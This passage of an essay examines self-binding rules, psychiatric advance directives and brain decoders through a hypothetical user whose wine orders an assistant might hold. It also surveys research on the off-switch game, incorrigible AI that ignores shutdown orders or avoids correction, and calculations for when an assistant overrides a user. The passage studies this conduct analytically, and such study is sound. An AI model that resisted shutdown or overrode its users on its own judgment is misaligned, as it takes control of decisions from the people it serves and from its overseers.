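According to Verbeek (2007), the social theorist Jon Elster thought that a person prefers whatever she chooses. On that definition, nobody can choose against their own preference, so Ulysses needs the ropes to remove the dangerous option before he starts to prefer it. He commits himself only if acting now removes at least one option he would otherwise have later and adds none.

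By this test, Dana commits herself to very little if she can cancel her rule in one sentence, because she can still get everything she could before. Even a rule she can't cancel removes only the option of ordering through the assistant, since she can still walk to the shop.

The American economist Thomas Schelling was more interested in who would enforce such commitments. His *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* (1982) describes people who behave as if two selves took turns in command. One self wants to smoke when it is in command, while the other wants neither of them ever to smoke. American law did little to enforce the second self's wishes. For instance, a guest at a weight-loss camp could not legally bind the managers to keep him there once he asked to leave.

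Schelling also wondered whether he could arrange for his bank to refuse his cheque unless he passed a diagnostic test showing that his authentic self had signed it. He concluded that he could arrange this only in very exceptional cases, usually by proving mental incompetence. A craving decoder connected to a shopping assistant would be a similar test, although it would detect a craving rather than an authentic self.

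### How psychiatric patients bind themselves

Some psychiatric patients authorise overrides in advance through a *self-binding directive*, in which they consent to compulsory admission or treatment under conditions they help to define. These directives mainly suit people with bipolar or psychotic disorders, who can usually make their own decisions but may refuse treatment during a crisis and regret it afterwards.

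The Netherlands has recognised these directives in law since 2008 and revised the rules in 2020. Under the text published by the Dutch government, people aged 16 or over can make one with the clinician responsible for their care if they are able to weigh their own interests. An independent doctor or other approved expert must confirm that ability. The directive must state the circumstances that call for compulsory care, the care allowed and its maximum length, when that care must end, how long the directive is valid, and which relatives or friends to contact. The patient can withdraw it early only by following the same steps, including the expert's assessment, so they can't simply cancel it during a crisis.

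The directive doesn't authorise treatment by itself. A public prosecutor has to ask a judge for an order and submit a report from a psychiatrist who has not treated the patient for at least a year. Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues (2023), in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, note that this process can take more than four weeks, which is a serious problem for patients who want help at the first warning signs.

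Few Dutch patients have made a directive. For *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, Van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023) interviewed seven who had one, along with 13 professionals and a policy expert. Most of the patients and professionals thought the main benefit was greater autonomy. Some interviewees said that a directive could make compulsion unnecessary, because reminding patients of what they had written could persuade them to accept treatment. An assistant could try the same by reading Dana's earlier instruction back to her.

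The largest body of opinion on self-binding comes from Britain, where the law does not specifically provide for it. In *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021) analysed a 2017 survey that the charity Bipolar UK sent to the 20,134 people on its mailing list. The survey asked whether it was a good idea for a care plan to bind people even if they no longer agreed with it during an episode of illness. Of 932 respondents with bipolar disorder, 77 per cent said yes, 13 per cent were neutral and 10 per cent said no.

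Of the 565 people who gave usable reasons, 82 per cent favoured self-binding. One supporter wrote that it "gives back the power to me." Among supporters, 89 per cent mentioned that illness distorted their thinking, while only 13 per cent mentioned practical benefits such as a lower risk of suicide.

About half of the 65 opponents had practical worries, such as a plan going out of date. Forty per cent thought their decisions could still be valid when they were ill, and the same proportion objected on grounds such as human rights or respect. One respondent enjoyed being manic, got important things done in that state, and expected psychiatrists to press for treatment anyway.

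These figures may overstate support. Only 5.6 per cent of the mailing list completed the survey, and the people who gave reasons were mostly white British, female and well educated. The question also opened with the statement that some people think self-binding is a good idea.

The survey is also a limited guide to Dana's case. Most respondents described a distinct change after which they could no longer decide properly, but someone who craves a glass of wine can usually still make decisions. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* notes that advocates have proposed such contracts for addiction too, and that these would usually apply when the patient is probably still legally competent. People who would sign such a contract for psychosis might not want one for a craving.

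### Dana's January instruction

In Dana's first case, her January ban on alcohol is reason enough to refuse the wine she asks for in March, whatever the decoder detects. The assistant should hold the order that evening, remind her of the ban, and offer to lift it from the next day, so that she loses only one evening's wine if she has changed her mind.

The decoder would matter more if Dana wanted a narrower rule that let her buy wine for dinner with friends but not on impulse. She might say, "Until 30 June, if I ask for alcohol and the decoder estimates at least a 90 per cent chance of a craving, hold the order until nine the next morning and then ask me again. I can cancel this rule with 24 hours' notice."

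### What the rule has to state

This version specifies a trigger, a decoder threshold, a permitted response, an expiry date and a way to cancel the authorisation. Each would cause a different problem if left out.

If Dana had described the trigger only as "when I'm not myself", the assistant's designers would have to decide which Dana is the real one, which is the power Berlin warned against. Her rule also requires both a craving and a request, so the assistant would not act on a craving she had during a film.

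If the rule didn't set a threshold, the company that makes the decoder would determine how often it applied, and could change this with a software update. A low threshold would stop more impulsive orders but also cause more false alarms. The rule should also cover missing readings, since Dana could otherwise avoid it in seconds by taking off the headset before she orders. The assistant could hold every order placed without a reading, but then she would have to wear the headset whenever she wanted to order wine for guests.

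If Dana asked only for "help" with cravings, the assistant might refuse her wine order, call her sister or block her bank card, when she may have wanted only the refusal. A Dutch directive avoids this problem by listing the care it permits. Holding an order overnight is also easier to justify than cancelling it, because Dana can still have the wine if she wants it in the morning.

An expiry date keeps a rule from still applying after the person's circumstances have changed. Without one, Dana might forget the rule and find three years later that the assistant won't order champagne for her wedding.

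How the person can cancel the rule is the hardest part to design. Schelling imagines a man who arranges to pay a penalty if anyone sees him smoking, and then learns that he is terminally ill and may as well smoke. He needs a way to cancel the arrangement. But if Dana could cancel hers immediately, she would probably do so when she most wanted a drink, and the rule would be useless. With a 24-hour delay, she can still cancel the rule, but it stays in force that evening.

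The assistant must also keep track of whether the rule still applies, which current models do unreliably. In *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six language models in simulated team chats. Each model promised someone a small job, such as booking a room, and then received a cancellation. When the models had no policy on who could cancel, one small model still did the job in 69 per cent of runs after the person who wanted it had cancelled it. Two larger models made the opposite mistake and dropped the job when a colleague told them to, in 83 and 89 per cent of runs.

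Dana's assistant might similarly enforce a rule that she has properly withdrawn, or drop a current rule because her flatmate says she no longer wants it. A written record should help. When Wei and colleagues had five models keep a list of their commitments, four stopped carrying out cancelled promises.

### Why January should bind March

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit describes a case that makes self-binding look more troubling. A young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals expects to inherit vast estates and wants to give the land to the peasants. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away unless his wife agrees to revoke it. He makes her promise never to agree, even if he asks. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist.

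Years later he asks her to revoke the document. The Prindle Institute (2022) thinks that she may refuse, but sees a difficulty if he is the same person who made the pledge. Someone who receives a promise can normally release the person who made it, so if the older man is the same person, he seems able to release his wife. If he is a different person, he can't release her, but then the young man gave away somebody else's land.

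One solution is to let people give up the power of release in advance. Schelling suggests that the law might allow contracts that do this, and argues that full freedom includes the freedom to bind oneself. If no assistant would keep to Dana's January rule, she would lose one of the ways she wanted to run her life.

This argument doesn't require the Dana of March to be a different person. She made the rule, and she bears its burdens. But the argument justifies a short-term rule better than a long-term one, because in January she could picture an evening in March fairly well, whereas the young nobleman knew little about the man he would be decades later. It also supports limits that she can eventually undo, for much the same reason that Mill would not enforce a slavery contract.

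Schelling questions whether the calmer self is a fair judge. He describes a film of *Moby Dick* in which sailors hold down Captain Ahab while a blacksmith sears the stump of his leg with a hot iron and Ahab begs them to stop. Schelling at first thought this an easy case, because in Ahab's place he would thank the sailors afterwards. He then wondered what his thanks would prove, since he would no longer be facing the iron when he gave them.

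The same doubt applies to the experiment proposed earlier, in which calm people would say how satisfied they were with the assistant's decisions. Their answers would leave out some of what it was like to want something badly and not get it. This omission matters little when a bottle of wine arrives a day late, but it would matter a great deal if a rule kept someone in severe distress for hours.

### A change of mind or a lapse

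Dana might ask for wine because she no longer thinks she shouldn't drink, or she might still think so and be having a *lapse*. A craving reading is poor evidence of which has happened, because people who have happily gone back to drinking can crave wine too.

Suppose the decoder detects a craving in 90 per cent of lapses and in 60 per cent of requests that follow a change of mind. If the two were equally likely beforehand, detecting a craving would raise the probability of a lapse only from 50 to 60 per cent, while detecting none would lower it to 20 per cent. So the decoder would give the assistant a better reason to allow an order than to block one.

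The content of Dana's request may be more revealing. Schelling reports Elster's proposal that the authentic self is usually the one that plans ahead and tries to constrain the other, which cares only about the present episode. Dana is probably lapsing if she says, "Just this once," but she has probably changed her mind if she says that she has decided to drink at weekends and wants a new rule from next month. Repeating the request the next morning also suggests a change of mind.

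Elster's test is biased towards planners, and Schelling doubts that people should look for an authentic self at all. "Both selves can be authentic," he writes, so the problem is how to treat them fairly. He adds that he writes about getting up in the morning only when he is awake, so the self that would rather stay in bed has no say. The overnight hold gives some weight to both of Dana's wishes, because it stops the impulsive purchase but lets her have the wine if she still wants it.

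### Pressure and ignorance

Self-binding can also disguise control by other people. Elster once treated constitutions as a way for societies to bind themselves, but in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) he moved closer to the historian Jens Arup Seip's view that people in politics try to bind only others. He pointed out that Ulysses had himself tied up but also put wax in his rowers' ears.

Schelling's strongest worry was that employers, judges or spouses would demand "voluntary" commitments. He cites a Los Angeles judge who offered probation instead of six months in jail to a woman convicted of welfare fraud if she agreed to be sterilised. A court or an employer might likewise require a craving decoder as a condition of probation or a job. If Dana agreed to her rule because her husband threatened to leave, the assistant couldn't justify refusing her wine by saying that she had chosen the rule freely.

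Scholten and colleagues suggest that a trusted relative or a neutral person, such as a peer support worker, could help draft a psychiatric directive to guard against undue influence. A relative would not help if the pressure came from the family. A simpler safeguard would be for the assistant to set up the rule with Dana alone and ask her again some days later whether she still wants it.

Not knowing the error rate also undermines Dana's consent. If the company told her that one hold in twenty would be a mistake and the true figure is one in three, she agreed to a different rule from the one she got. Before she authorises anything, the assistant could run the decoder for a month without acting on it, then show her which orders it would have held so that she can see how many she regretted.

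### What the signal adds to a delay or a friend

Dana could get much of the same protection without a decoder by asking the assistant to wait an hour before it places any order for alcohol. Schelling calls mandatory delay the law's chief mechanism against rash decisions, and it works when the impulse passes before the wait is over. A delay doesn't require the assistant to collect her brain data or interpret it correctly. It also slows down orders she places calmly, but she can usually order wine for a dinner party an hour earlier.

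Dana could also name a friend who has to approve the order. Psychiatric directives often rely on someone close to the patient to notice the warning signs. A friend can ask what the wine is for and recognise a situation that Dana didn't foresee when she made the rule. But the friend may be asleep, give in to pleading, or have their own views about how much Dana should drink.

A decoder would be available at midnight, and Dana couldn't change its reading by arguing. Its main advantage is that it could let her calm orders through without delay, which matters most when waiting would be expensive. Someone who trades shares for a living can't wait an hour before every sale, but might want to wait before selling in a panic. Even then, the decoder couldn't determine whether the panic was justified, and in a real crash the delay could be ruinous.

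The month's trial could show Dana whether the decoder is worth using for wine orders. She could compare the orders it would have held with those she would have dropped after an hour's wait. If the wait alone would have prevented nearly all the purchases she regretted, she would have little reason to let the assistant monitor her brain for this purpose.

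## Weighing all the evidence, and asking when it conflicts

An advance authorisation covers only the conflicts Dana foresaw when she made it. In other conflicts, the assistant has her request, her past behaviour and perhaps a decoder's reading, but no instruction about how to combine them. Many AI researchers would treat all three as noisy evidence of her goal, which the assistant can't observe directly. The assistant would then give more weight to the more reliable evidence, and if too much doubt remains, it can ask her.

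### One hidden goal and many clues

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) set out the mathematics of this view in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*. People show robots what they want in many ways besides giving instructions. They push a robot aside or switch it off, and they leave shoes lined up by the door, which suggests that somebody cares how they are arranged. Jeon and colleagues treat each of these as a choice from a set of options, even if the person never thought of it as one. Someone who switches a robot off, for example, could have left it running.

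Their model assumes that the better an option serves a person's goal, the more likely she is to pick it. Let *r*(*c*) be a score for how well the result of option *c* serves the goal. The probability that she picks *c* is then

P(*c* | *r*) = exp(*β* · *r*(*c*)) ÷ Σ exp(*β* · *r*(*c′*))

where the sum runs over every option *c′* that she could have picked. The number *β* describes how reliably she serves her own goal. If *β* is zero she picks at random, and as it grows she picks the best option more and more often.

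If Dana wants Rioja, asking for Rioja might score 1 and asking for Merlot 0. With a *β* of 3 she would ask for Rioja 95 per cent of the time, and with a *β* of 1 only 73 per cent. The assistant applies the formula in reverse, raising the probability of any goal that would have made her request likely. If it considered the two wines equally likely beforehand and Dana's *β* is 3, it becomes 95 per cent sure she wants Rioja when she asks for it.

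The formula also takes account of what people could have said but didn't. A robot told not to go into the water could obey by standing still. But a person who wanted it to stand still would probably have said so, so the robot should infer that the person wants it to go around the water.

The assistant combines several clues by multiplying their probabilities, which is correct only if the clues are independent once the goal is known. Dana's dread of the gym and her cancelled sessions may not be independent, so multiplying them could count the same reluctance twice.

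Involuntary brain signals fit the model less well than words and choices do. The formula assumes that Dana tends to choose signals that serve her goals, but she doesn't choose her cravings, so it can't predict how often she will have one. Someone has to measure how often the decoder gives each reading when people want something and when they don't. The model also has to assume that *β* is positive, since Armstrong and Mindermann's proof implies that Dana's behaviour alone can't show it. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a wrong model of the person may learn a worse goal than its designer could have written by hand.

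### When disobeying helps, and when it backfires

If an instruction is only a clue to what a person wants, an assistant might do better by sometimes ignoring it. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) shows when this is the case in a model where a person who knows what she wants gives a robot a series of orders, some of them mistaken. The paper compares a robot that follows every order with one that uses all the orders so far to estimate her goal, then does whatever best serves that estimate.

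They proved that with a correct model of the person, the best robot of the second kind never does worse on average than the obedient one, and does better if she makes mistakes. A long record helps because her goal stays the same while her mistakes vary. But people's goals do change. If Dana has ordered decaf every evening for a month and then decides she wants regular coffee, a robot built on this model would tend to treat her new order as a mistake.

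The advantage can also disappear when the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about. In simulations, robots with such gaps disobeyed more than they should have, and some did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose models included irrelevant factors obeyed more than necessary but still did better than the obedient one. So an assistant whose model covered Dana's taste, budget and health but not hospitality might refuse her the wine she wanted for her guests.

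Milli and colleagues also tested a way to detect these gaps. The robot obeys its first ten orders regardless, and checks whether each one, taken alone, makes sense for some goal it can represent. If too many don't, its model is probably missing something, so it keeps obeying. This robot did better than one without the check when considerations were missing from its model, and just as well when none were. The researchers concluded that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but for now should "err on the side of obedience".

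### Deference that depends on doubt

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) had used similar reasoning to explain why an AI might let people stop it. In the game, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while a person decides whether to switch it off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for her, but it is unsure what that is. If she always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the other two options, and it is better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad for her.

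Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, illustrates this with an assistant considering whether to book an expensive hotel for a user called Alice. It believes the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere from −40 to 60. Booking at once is worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks first, she approves 60 per cent of the time, and the bookings she approves are worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18.

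If the assistant is more confident and puts the value between −10 and 90, booking at once is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5, so asking has almost no advantage. Neth calculates that the assistant does better by booking without asking if Alice's answers misrepresent what she wants more than about 1.2 per cent of the time. This might happen because the assistant mishears her or because she is deceiving herself.

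A good brain decoder could weaken deference in both ways. It would make the assistant more certain of what Dana wants, and it would give the assistant a reason to trust her answers less whenever it showed that she had misdescribed her wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged a related limit of their game, in which the robot can learn about the person's goal only from her decision. If the robot had another source, it might disable its off switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

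This worry is known as the problem of *fully updated deference*. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* compares the uncertain AI to someone who must pursue whatever is written in a sealed envelope. The AI accepts correction because each correction reveals something about the contents, but once it has learned all it can, it no longer has that reason to accept correction. One reply is that an AI that has learned the contents correctly no longer needs correcting, so the real difficulty is making sure it does learn them correctly.

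*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows the danger of relying on an AI's account of what a person values. In the paper's example game, there is a one-in-ten chance that a programming error has reversed part of that account. In half of those cases, the AI ignores the person's order to shut down and she loses 50 points. She gains at most 2 points in the other cases, so she loses on average whatever orders she gives. With a built-in rule that makes the AI shut down on command, she gains 0.9 points on average. But the rule fails in versions of the game where the AI can avoid situations in which she could order a shutdown.

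Later work has mostly added conditions to the original result. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, modelled people who make mistakes when options are hard to tell apart, and confirmed that an AI will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what they want. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, found that an AI with information the person lacks will sometimes avoid shutdown even if the person is perfectly rational. An assistant with a decoder would have such information about Dana herself, unless it showed her the readings.

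### What one warning from the decoder is worth

Researchers now apply the same reasoning to assistants built on language models. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes a method that simulates how much better the assistant would act after asking a question, subtracts a penalty for asking, and compares the result with acting at once. The method also accounts for whether the user could easily correct a mistake afterwards, in which case it may be best to act without asking.

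A similar calculation works for brain signals. Suppose one in ten of Dana's instructions doesn't match her goal, perhaps because she misspoke or saw the wrong bottle. A decoder flags 80 per cent of these mismatches, but also 20 per cent of the instructions that do match. Of 100 instructions, it flags 8 of the 10 mismatches and 18 of the 90 matches. So only 8 of its 26 warnings, or 31 per cent, are right.

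What the assistant should do about a warning depends on how harmful each mistake would be. Suppose carrying out a mismatched instruction has a harm score of 4, overriding a matching one scores 10, and asking scores 1. These numbers are invented, but it is reasonable to give a wrong override the highest score, because Dana loses both the wine and control of the decision. After a warning, the expected harm is 0.31 × 4, or about 1.2, for obeying and 0.69 × 10, or 6.9, for overriding. It is 1.0 for asking if her answer settles the matter, so the assistant should ask.

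More generally, let *p* be the probability that an instruction doesn't match her goal. Asking has a lower expected loss than obeying when 4*p* is more than 1, so the assistant should ask when *p* is above 25 per cent. Overriding has a lower expected loss than asking only when 10(1 − *p*) is less than 1, that is, when *p* is above 90 per cent. When the decoder gives no warning, *p* is under 3 per cent and the assistant should obey.

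Changing one assumption at a time shows how much depends on each:

| Change to the example | Chance that a warning is right | Cost of obeying | Cost of overriding | Cost of asking | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 1.2 | 6.9 | 1.0 | Ask |
| Only 1 instruction in 20 is a mismatch | 17% | 0.7 | 8.3 | 1.0 | Obey |
| Decoder flags 95% of mismatches and 5% of matches | 68% | 2.7 | 3.2 | 1.0 | Ask |
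| Decoder flags 99% of mismatches and 1% of matches | 92% | 3.7 | 0.8 | 1.0 | Override |
| Wrongly obeying costs 40 | 31% | 12.3 | 6.9 | 1.0 | Ask |
| Asking costs 2 | 31% | 1.2 | 6.9 | 2.0 | Obey |

Even a decoder that makes one mistake in twenty doesn't justify an override here. To justify one, the decoder would have to be at least 81 times as likely to flag a mismatch as a match. If it caught 80 per cent of mismatches, it would have to wrongly flag no more than about 1 per cent of matching instructions.

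The decoder matters less when the stakes are higher. If wrongly obeying is 40 times as bad as asking, as it might be for a large bank transfer, the assistant should ask whenever *p* is above 2.5 per cent. Even for instructions the decoder hasn't flagged, *p* is just above that level, so the assistant should confirm every such transfer, as many banks already do without brain data.

In the original example, the decoder helps only a little. Over 100 instructions, obeying every time leads to a total loss of 40. Asking about each flagged instruction reduces the loss to 34, with 26 from the questions and 8 from the two mismatches that the decoder missed. Overriding every flagged instruction would raise it to 188. If each question added 1.25 to the loss instead of 1, Dana would be better off without the decoder.

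Questions could easily become that burdensome, since she would get 26 of them and 18 would be unnecessary. Under the calculation, if the penalty for a question is 2, the assistant should override once it is 80 per cent sure of a mismatch, instead of 90. If the penalty is 3, asking is never the best option, and the assistant should override once it is more than about 71 per cent sure. Questions are a greater burden for someone who needs a minute to spell out each answer than for a fluent speaker, so, disturbingly, the assistant would override her on weaker evidence. She may also be less able to get the wine another way.

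*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the best question is the one whose answer would most reduce the uncertainty that affects the decision, and that this may not be about what the assistant is least sure of. It also warns against asking users for facts they may not know. After an error response, the assistant might be most uncertain about what caused it. Dana might not know either, but she can easily say whether this is the bottle she meant.

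Language models are not yet very reliable at choosing when to ask for clarification. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) had three older OpenAI models follow recorded instructions about which piece to place. When the pieces were images, GPT-5 asked for clarification on 16.7 per cent of turns, GPT-5.5 on 6.2 per cent and GPT-4.1 on 3.5 per cent. GPT-5 asked on 22.3 per cent of turns where the worker in the recording had placed the wrong piece, about twice the 11.1 per cent on other turns. Its questions were better timed than random, but it asked nothing on most of the turns where a question would probably have helped.

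### Two designs that can hold back

In *Slow-Fast Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Nagarajan (2026) proposes a gate that decides how much freedom an AI helper should have at each moment. Its five inputs are the decoder's evidence, the uncertainty of that evidence, the stakes, the user's state (such as tiredness), and goals that the user or a clinician has set.

The gate then selects one of three modes. In fast mode, when the evidence is strong and little is at stake, the helper completes a word or smooths a movement without asking. In guarded mode, when uncertainty is moderate, it might show several options or ask for a quick confirmation. In slow mode, when uncertainty or the stakes are high, it requires explicit confirmation, takes no action, or returns control to the user. The goals are partly meant to prevent *neuroadaptive overfitting*, in which a system adapts to short-term signs of success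 in ways that work against what the user wants in the long run.

Nagarajan presents this as a framework to test and leaves the thresholds to each application. Setting them may be hard, because some inputs are reasons both for and against asking. When Dana is tired, she is more likely to misspeak, which is a reason to ask, but she also finds questions more of a burden. Nagarajan suggests testing whether a gate helps by keeping the decoded brain activity the same and changing only the rules for assistance. Researchers could then separate the effect of those rules from that of decoding errors.

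Nguyen and Mayer (2026), in *When Noticing Is Not a Command*, propose a cleaning robot for people with motor impairments that treats brain signals as suggestions. Someone who notices a spill may not want a robot to clean it up while guests are there. If an EEG decoder estimates that the user has probably noticed something that needs cleaning, the robot chimes softly or turns on a light, but doesn't move. A second EEG decoder classifies the brain's response to this cue as confirmation, veto or hesitation. The robot cleans only if both estimates exceed their thresholds.

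Nobody has built this robot yet. Nguyen and Mayer plan to start with a study in which an experimenter secretly controls the robot while participants wear EEG headsets. After each scene, participants will say whether they wanted the robot to act, and the researchers will use those answers to label the EEG recordings. They acknowledge that the brain's responses to noticing a mess and to approving a clean-up may overlap too much for a decoder to tell them apart.

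Doing nothing when in doubt is a sensible default for a robot that nobody has instructed, but Dana has asked her assistant to buy wine, so doing nothing would mean refusing her. If the assistant treated a brain signal as a suggestion, it would offer to change or cancel the order, and buy the wine unless she clearly accepted the offer. The robot's second decoder also reads an involuntary response, so a "confirm" reading is only evidence that the user approves. A person who can nod, speak or give a deliberate neural command should be able to answer that way instead.

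### A fixed priority for words

Groll would object that the calculation treats Dana's instruction as evidence of her goal rather than as a decision. Its threshold for overriding her is high, but an accurate enough decoder would still meet it.

Designers could answer this objection by giving Dana's words a fixed priority that the evidence can't outweigh. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, does something similar for off switches. His AI receives separate scores for waiting for a person's decision, keeping its off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding effects that are hard to reverse and, last, being useful. Because the usefulness score has a maximum, the weights can be set so that no gain in usefulness makes up for failing to wait. If an assistant could never gain more than 20 points by overriding Dana, a penalty of 21 points would be enough to stop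 it.

Nayebi proves that the AI always defers in a single round of the off-switch game. He also proves a limit on how often it will break the rules in longer tasks and when it has learned its scores imperfectly. But he shows that deference alone doesn't guarantee good results, since people benefit only if they reliably stop harmful actions.

His AI defers by waiting for permission, while Dana's assistant would defer by carrying out her current instruction unless she had authorised an exception. It would still need to weigh evidence to decide which wine she meant by "a bottle of red", whether she was joking, and whether to check an order with her. But once she answered, it would have to do as she said.

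This priority has only a small disadvantage when the assistant has time to ask. With the most accurate decoder in the table, asking has a cost of 1.0 and overriding 0.8, so respecting Dana's decision adds only 0.2 per warning. The disadvantage is much larger when there is no time for a question. If someone in a powered wheelchair gives a mistaken command at the top of a staircase, obeying would have a far higher cost than overriding with the same decoder, even before allowing for the danger of a fall. The user could authorise the wheelchair in advance to brake there until she repeats the command.

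## How well decoders read wants and intentions

In the worked example about Dana's instructions, a decoder could justify an override only if it made no more than about one mistake in a hundred. Some decoders are now that accurate, but they decode words that a person is trying to say. Decoders that estimate what people want or feel are much less accurate, and their accuracy is harder to measure.

### Words that people mean to produce

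T15, the man who moves his mouse pointer by imagining movements, also speaks through his implant. He has ALS, and strangers can no longer understand his speech. As he tries to say a sentence, a neural network estimates every 80 milliseconds which speech sound he is attempting, and a language model turns the sounds into likely words. When he repeated sentences from a screen, more than 99 per cent of the words were correct, according to *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*.

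The system makes more mistakes with his own sentences. Over nearly two years at home he produced 183,060 of them, at an average of 56 words a minute, and rated the accuracy of each one. The system got 53 per cent exactly right the first time. He corrected another 13 per cent and rated 26 per cent as mostly correct, a category that included "very decision because you will see so many jokes". Nobody else knows what he meant to say, so the researchers rely on his ratings to measure accuracy in daily life. When they retrain the decoder on his conversations, they use only sentences he has confirmed.

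Trying to speak is tiring for people with paralysis. Kunz, Krasa and colleagues therefore tested whether implants could decode *inner speech*, the words people imagine saying without trying to move (*Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, 2025). Three participants imagined saying sentences the researchers had given them. With a vocabulary of 50 words, the system got between 14 and 33 per cent of the words wrong. For the two participants who tried a vocabulary of 125,000 words, the error rate was between 26 and 54 per cent.

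The best results without surgery come from Meta. Its researchers use magnetoencephalography (MEG), in which a helmet-like scanner measures the brain's magnetic fields. For *Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings* (Zhang, Levy and colleagues, 2026), nine people each spent ten hours in the scanner, typing 22,000 sentences between them. The decoder got 39 per cent of words wrong on average, and Meta reports 22 per cent for the best participant.

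Dana could not wear an MEG scanner while she cooks, so her headset would use EEG. *Brain-to-Text Decoding* (2025) reports an earlier Meta experiment in which 35 volunteers typed sentences they had just memorised. The system got 32 per cent of the characters wrong with MEG and 67 per cent with EEG.

These systems succeed partly because the task suits them. In most of the tests, the researchers knew the right answer because they had chosen the sentence. There are only a few dozen speech sounds or keys to tell apart, and the rules of language make some guesses far more likely than others. Meta's system also seems to work mainly by picking up commands to the fingers. Dolan reports in *Scientists decode typed sentences from brain activity without surgery* that its wrong guesses tended to be letters next to the right key. The Next Web's *Meta’s AI reads typed sentences from the brain, no surgery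 required* (2026) points out that the people who most need such a system can't type, so they can't train it by typing.

Even a perfect speech decoder would give the assistant only the words Dana is trying to say. If she tries to say "Order me a bottle of wine", the decoder should output those words whether she is thirsty, joking or reading from a script. The assistant would have her stated instruction but couldn't tell from it whether she wants the wine.

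### Keeping inner speech out of the output

As decoders get better at reading inner speech, the risk grows that they will pass on words a person never meant to share. Kunz and colleagues found that imagining a word produces much the same pattern in the motor cortex as trying to say it, but weaker. A decoder trained only on attempted speech could decode inner speech better than chance.

The researchers also looked for inner speech that they hadn't asked participants to produce. Two participants counted coloured shapes on a screen without being told to count in words, and a decoder limited to number words produced numbers that tended to rise as they counted. But when participants thought freely, for example about a favourite film quotation, most of the output was gibberish.

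Hearing a word also activates some of these areas. For one participant, a classifier could identify which of seven words she was hearing 92 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for words she was trying to say aloud. The researchers tested hearing and speaking separately, so this doesn't show that a speech implant would confuse them in daily use. But an assistant can't assume that the user meant to say every word decoded from their motor cortex, because they may have only heard it, for example on television.

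Kunz and colleagues tested two safeguards. The first is for people who use attempted speech. The researchers trained a decoder on attempted and inner speech but labelled all the inner speech as silence, so that it learned to output nothing in response to inner speech. The decoder can distinguish the two because attempted speech also changes the overall level of brain activity in a way that inner speech doesn't, a difference the researchers call "motor intent". It still decoded attempted speech just as well and mostly ignored inner speech, but they have tested it only on recordings.

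The second safeguard, for people who want to use inner speech, makes the system ignore everything until the user silently says a keyword. In live tests with one participant, the system was right 98.75 per cent of the time about whether she had said the keyword. There were few trials, so the true figure could be as low as 93 per cent.

The keyword turns the inner speech that follows into a deliberate neural command, much like the "mental assertions" that Räikkä was willing to treat as speech. Neither safeguard would work for an involuntary signal, such as a craving or an error response, because both rely on people doing something different when they want to communicate. The safeguards also control only what one decoder outputs. The implant still records the activity, and someone could run another decoder on it.

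### From brain activity to a state of mind

A speech decoder looks for a pattern that a person produces on purpose. To detect a want, researchers usually look for brain activity that accompanied wanting in earlier experiments, and infer the want when they find it. Neuroscientists call this *reverse inference*. The inference can be wrong because the same activity may accompany other states.

Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, measured how serious the problem is for one well-known case. Broca's area, towards the front of the left side of the brain, is active in many language tasks. He searched a database of brain-imaging experiments to see how often a region there was active in language comparisons and in all others:

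| | Region active | Region not active |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 166 | 703 |
| Everything else | 199 | 2,154 |

The region was active in 19 per cent of the language comparisons and 8.5 per cent of the others, so activity there is about 2.3 times as likely when a task involves language. If a researcher initially puts the chance that someone is using language at 50 per cent, seeing the region active raises that estimate to 69 per cent. A starting estimate of 10 per cent rises only to 20 per cent.

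A much smaller region centred on the same point gave a ratio of 4.5, which would raise a 50 per cent chance to 82 per cent. Poldrack warns that the database sorted experiments into very coarse categories, so these figures are rough.

Researchers have often inferred pleasure or desire from activity in a brain region without considering what else activates that region. One study of rats compared nursing pups with taking cocaine. Nursing produced more activity in the striatum, a deep structure that responds to rewards, so the researchers concluded that nursing was more rewarding. That conclusion follows only if the striatum responds to little besides reward.

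Poldrack's *Inferring mental states from neuroimaging data* quotes a 2007 claim that pictures of the American politician Fred Thompson had activated voters' inferior frontal cortex, "a brain structure associated with empathy". That region also includes Broca's area, which is involved in language, so the voters could equally have been thinking of words to describe him.

Newer decoders avoid some of this by using patterns across many brain areas. *The functional neurobiology of negative affective traits* reports that such patterns track emotional states much better and more consistently than single regions do. But a pattern is also weak evidence of one state if other states produce it. Decoders do best when they only have to choose among a few possibilities, as Chandler (2025) notes in *Inferring Mental States from Brain Data*. In a laboratory, a decoder might only have to tell whether a participant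 is looking at food or furniture. At home, Dana could be hungry, bored, excited about a phone call, or in a state absent from the decoder's training data, and the decoder would still output whichever of its labels fitted best.

Chandler points out that people make reverse inferences about one another all the time. A smile usually means amusement, but people also smile when embarrassed or under stress. Friends learn to tell the difference by seeing each other in many situations over the years. A decoder could improve in the same way, but it would need recordings of Dana in far more situations than any laboratory has tested.

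### The same brain on another day

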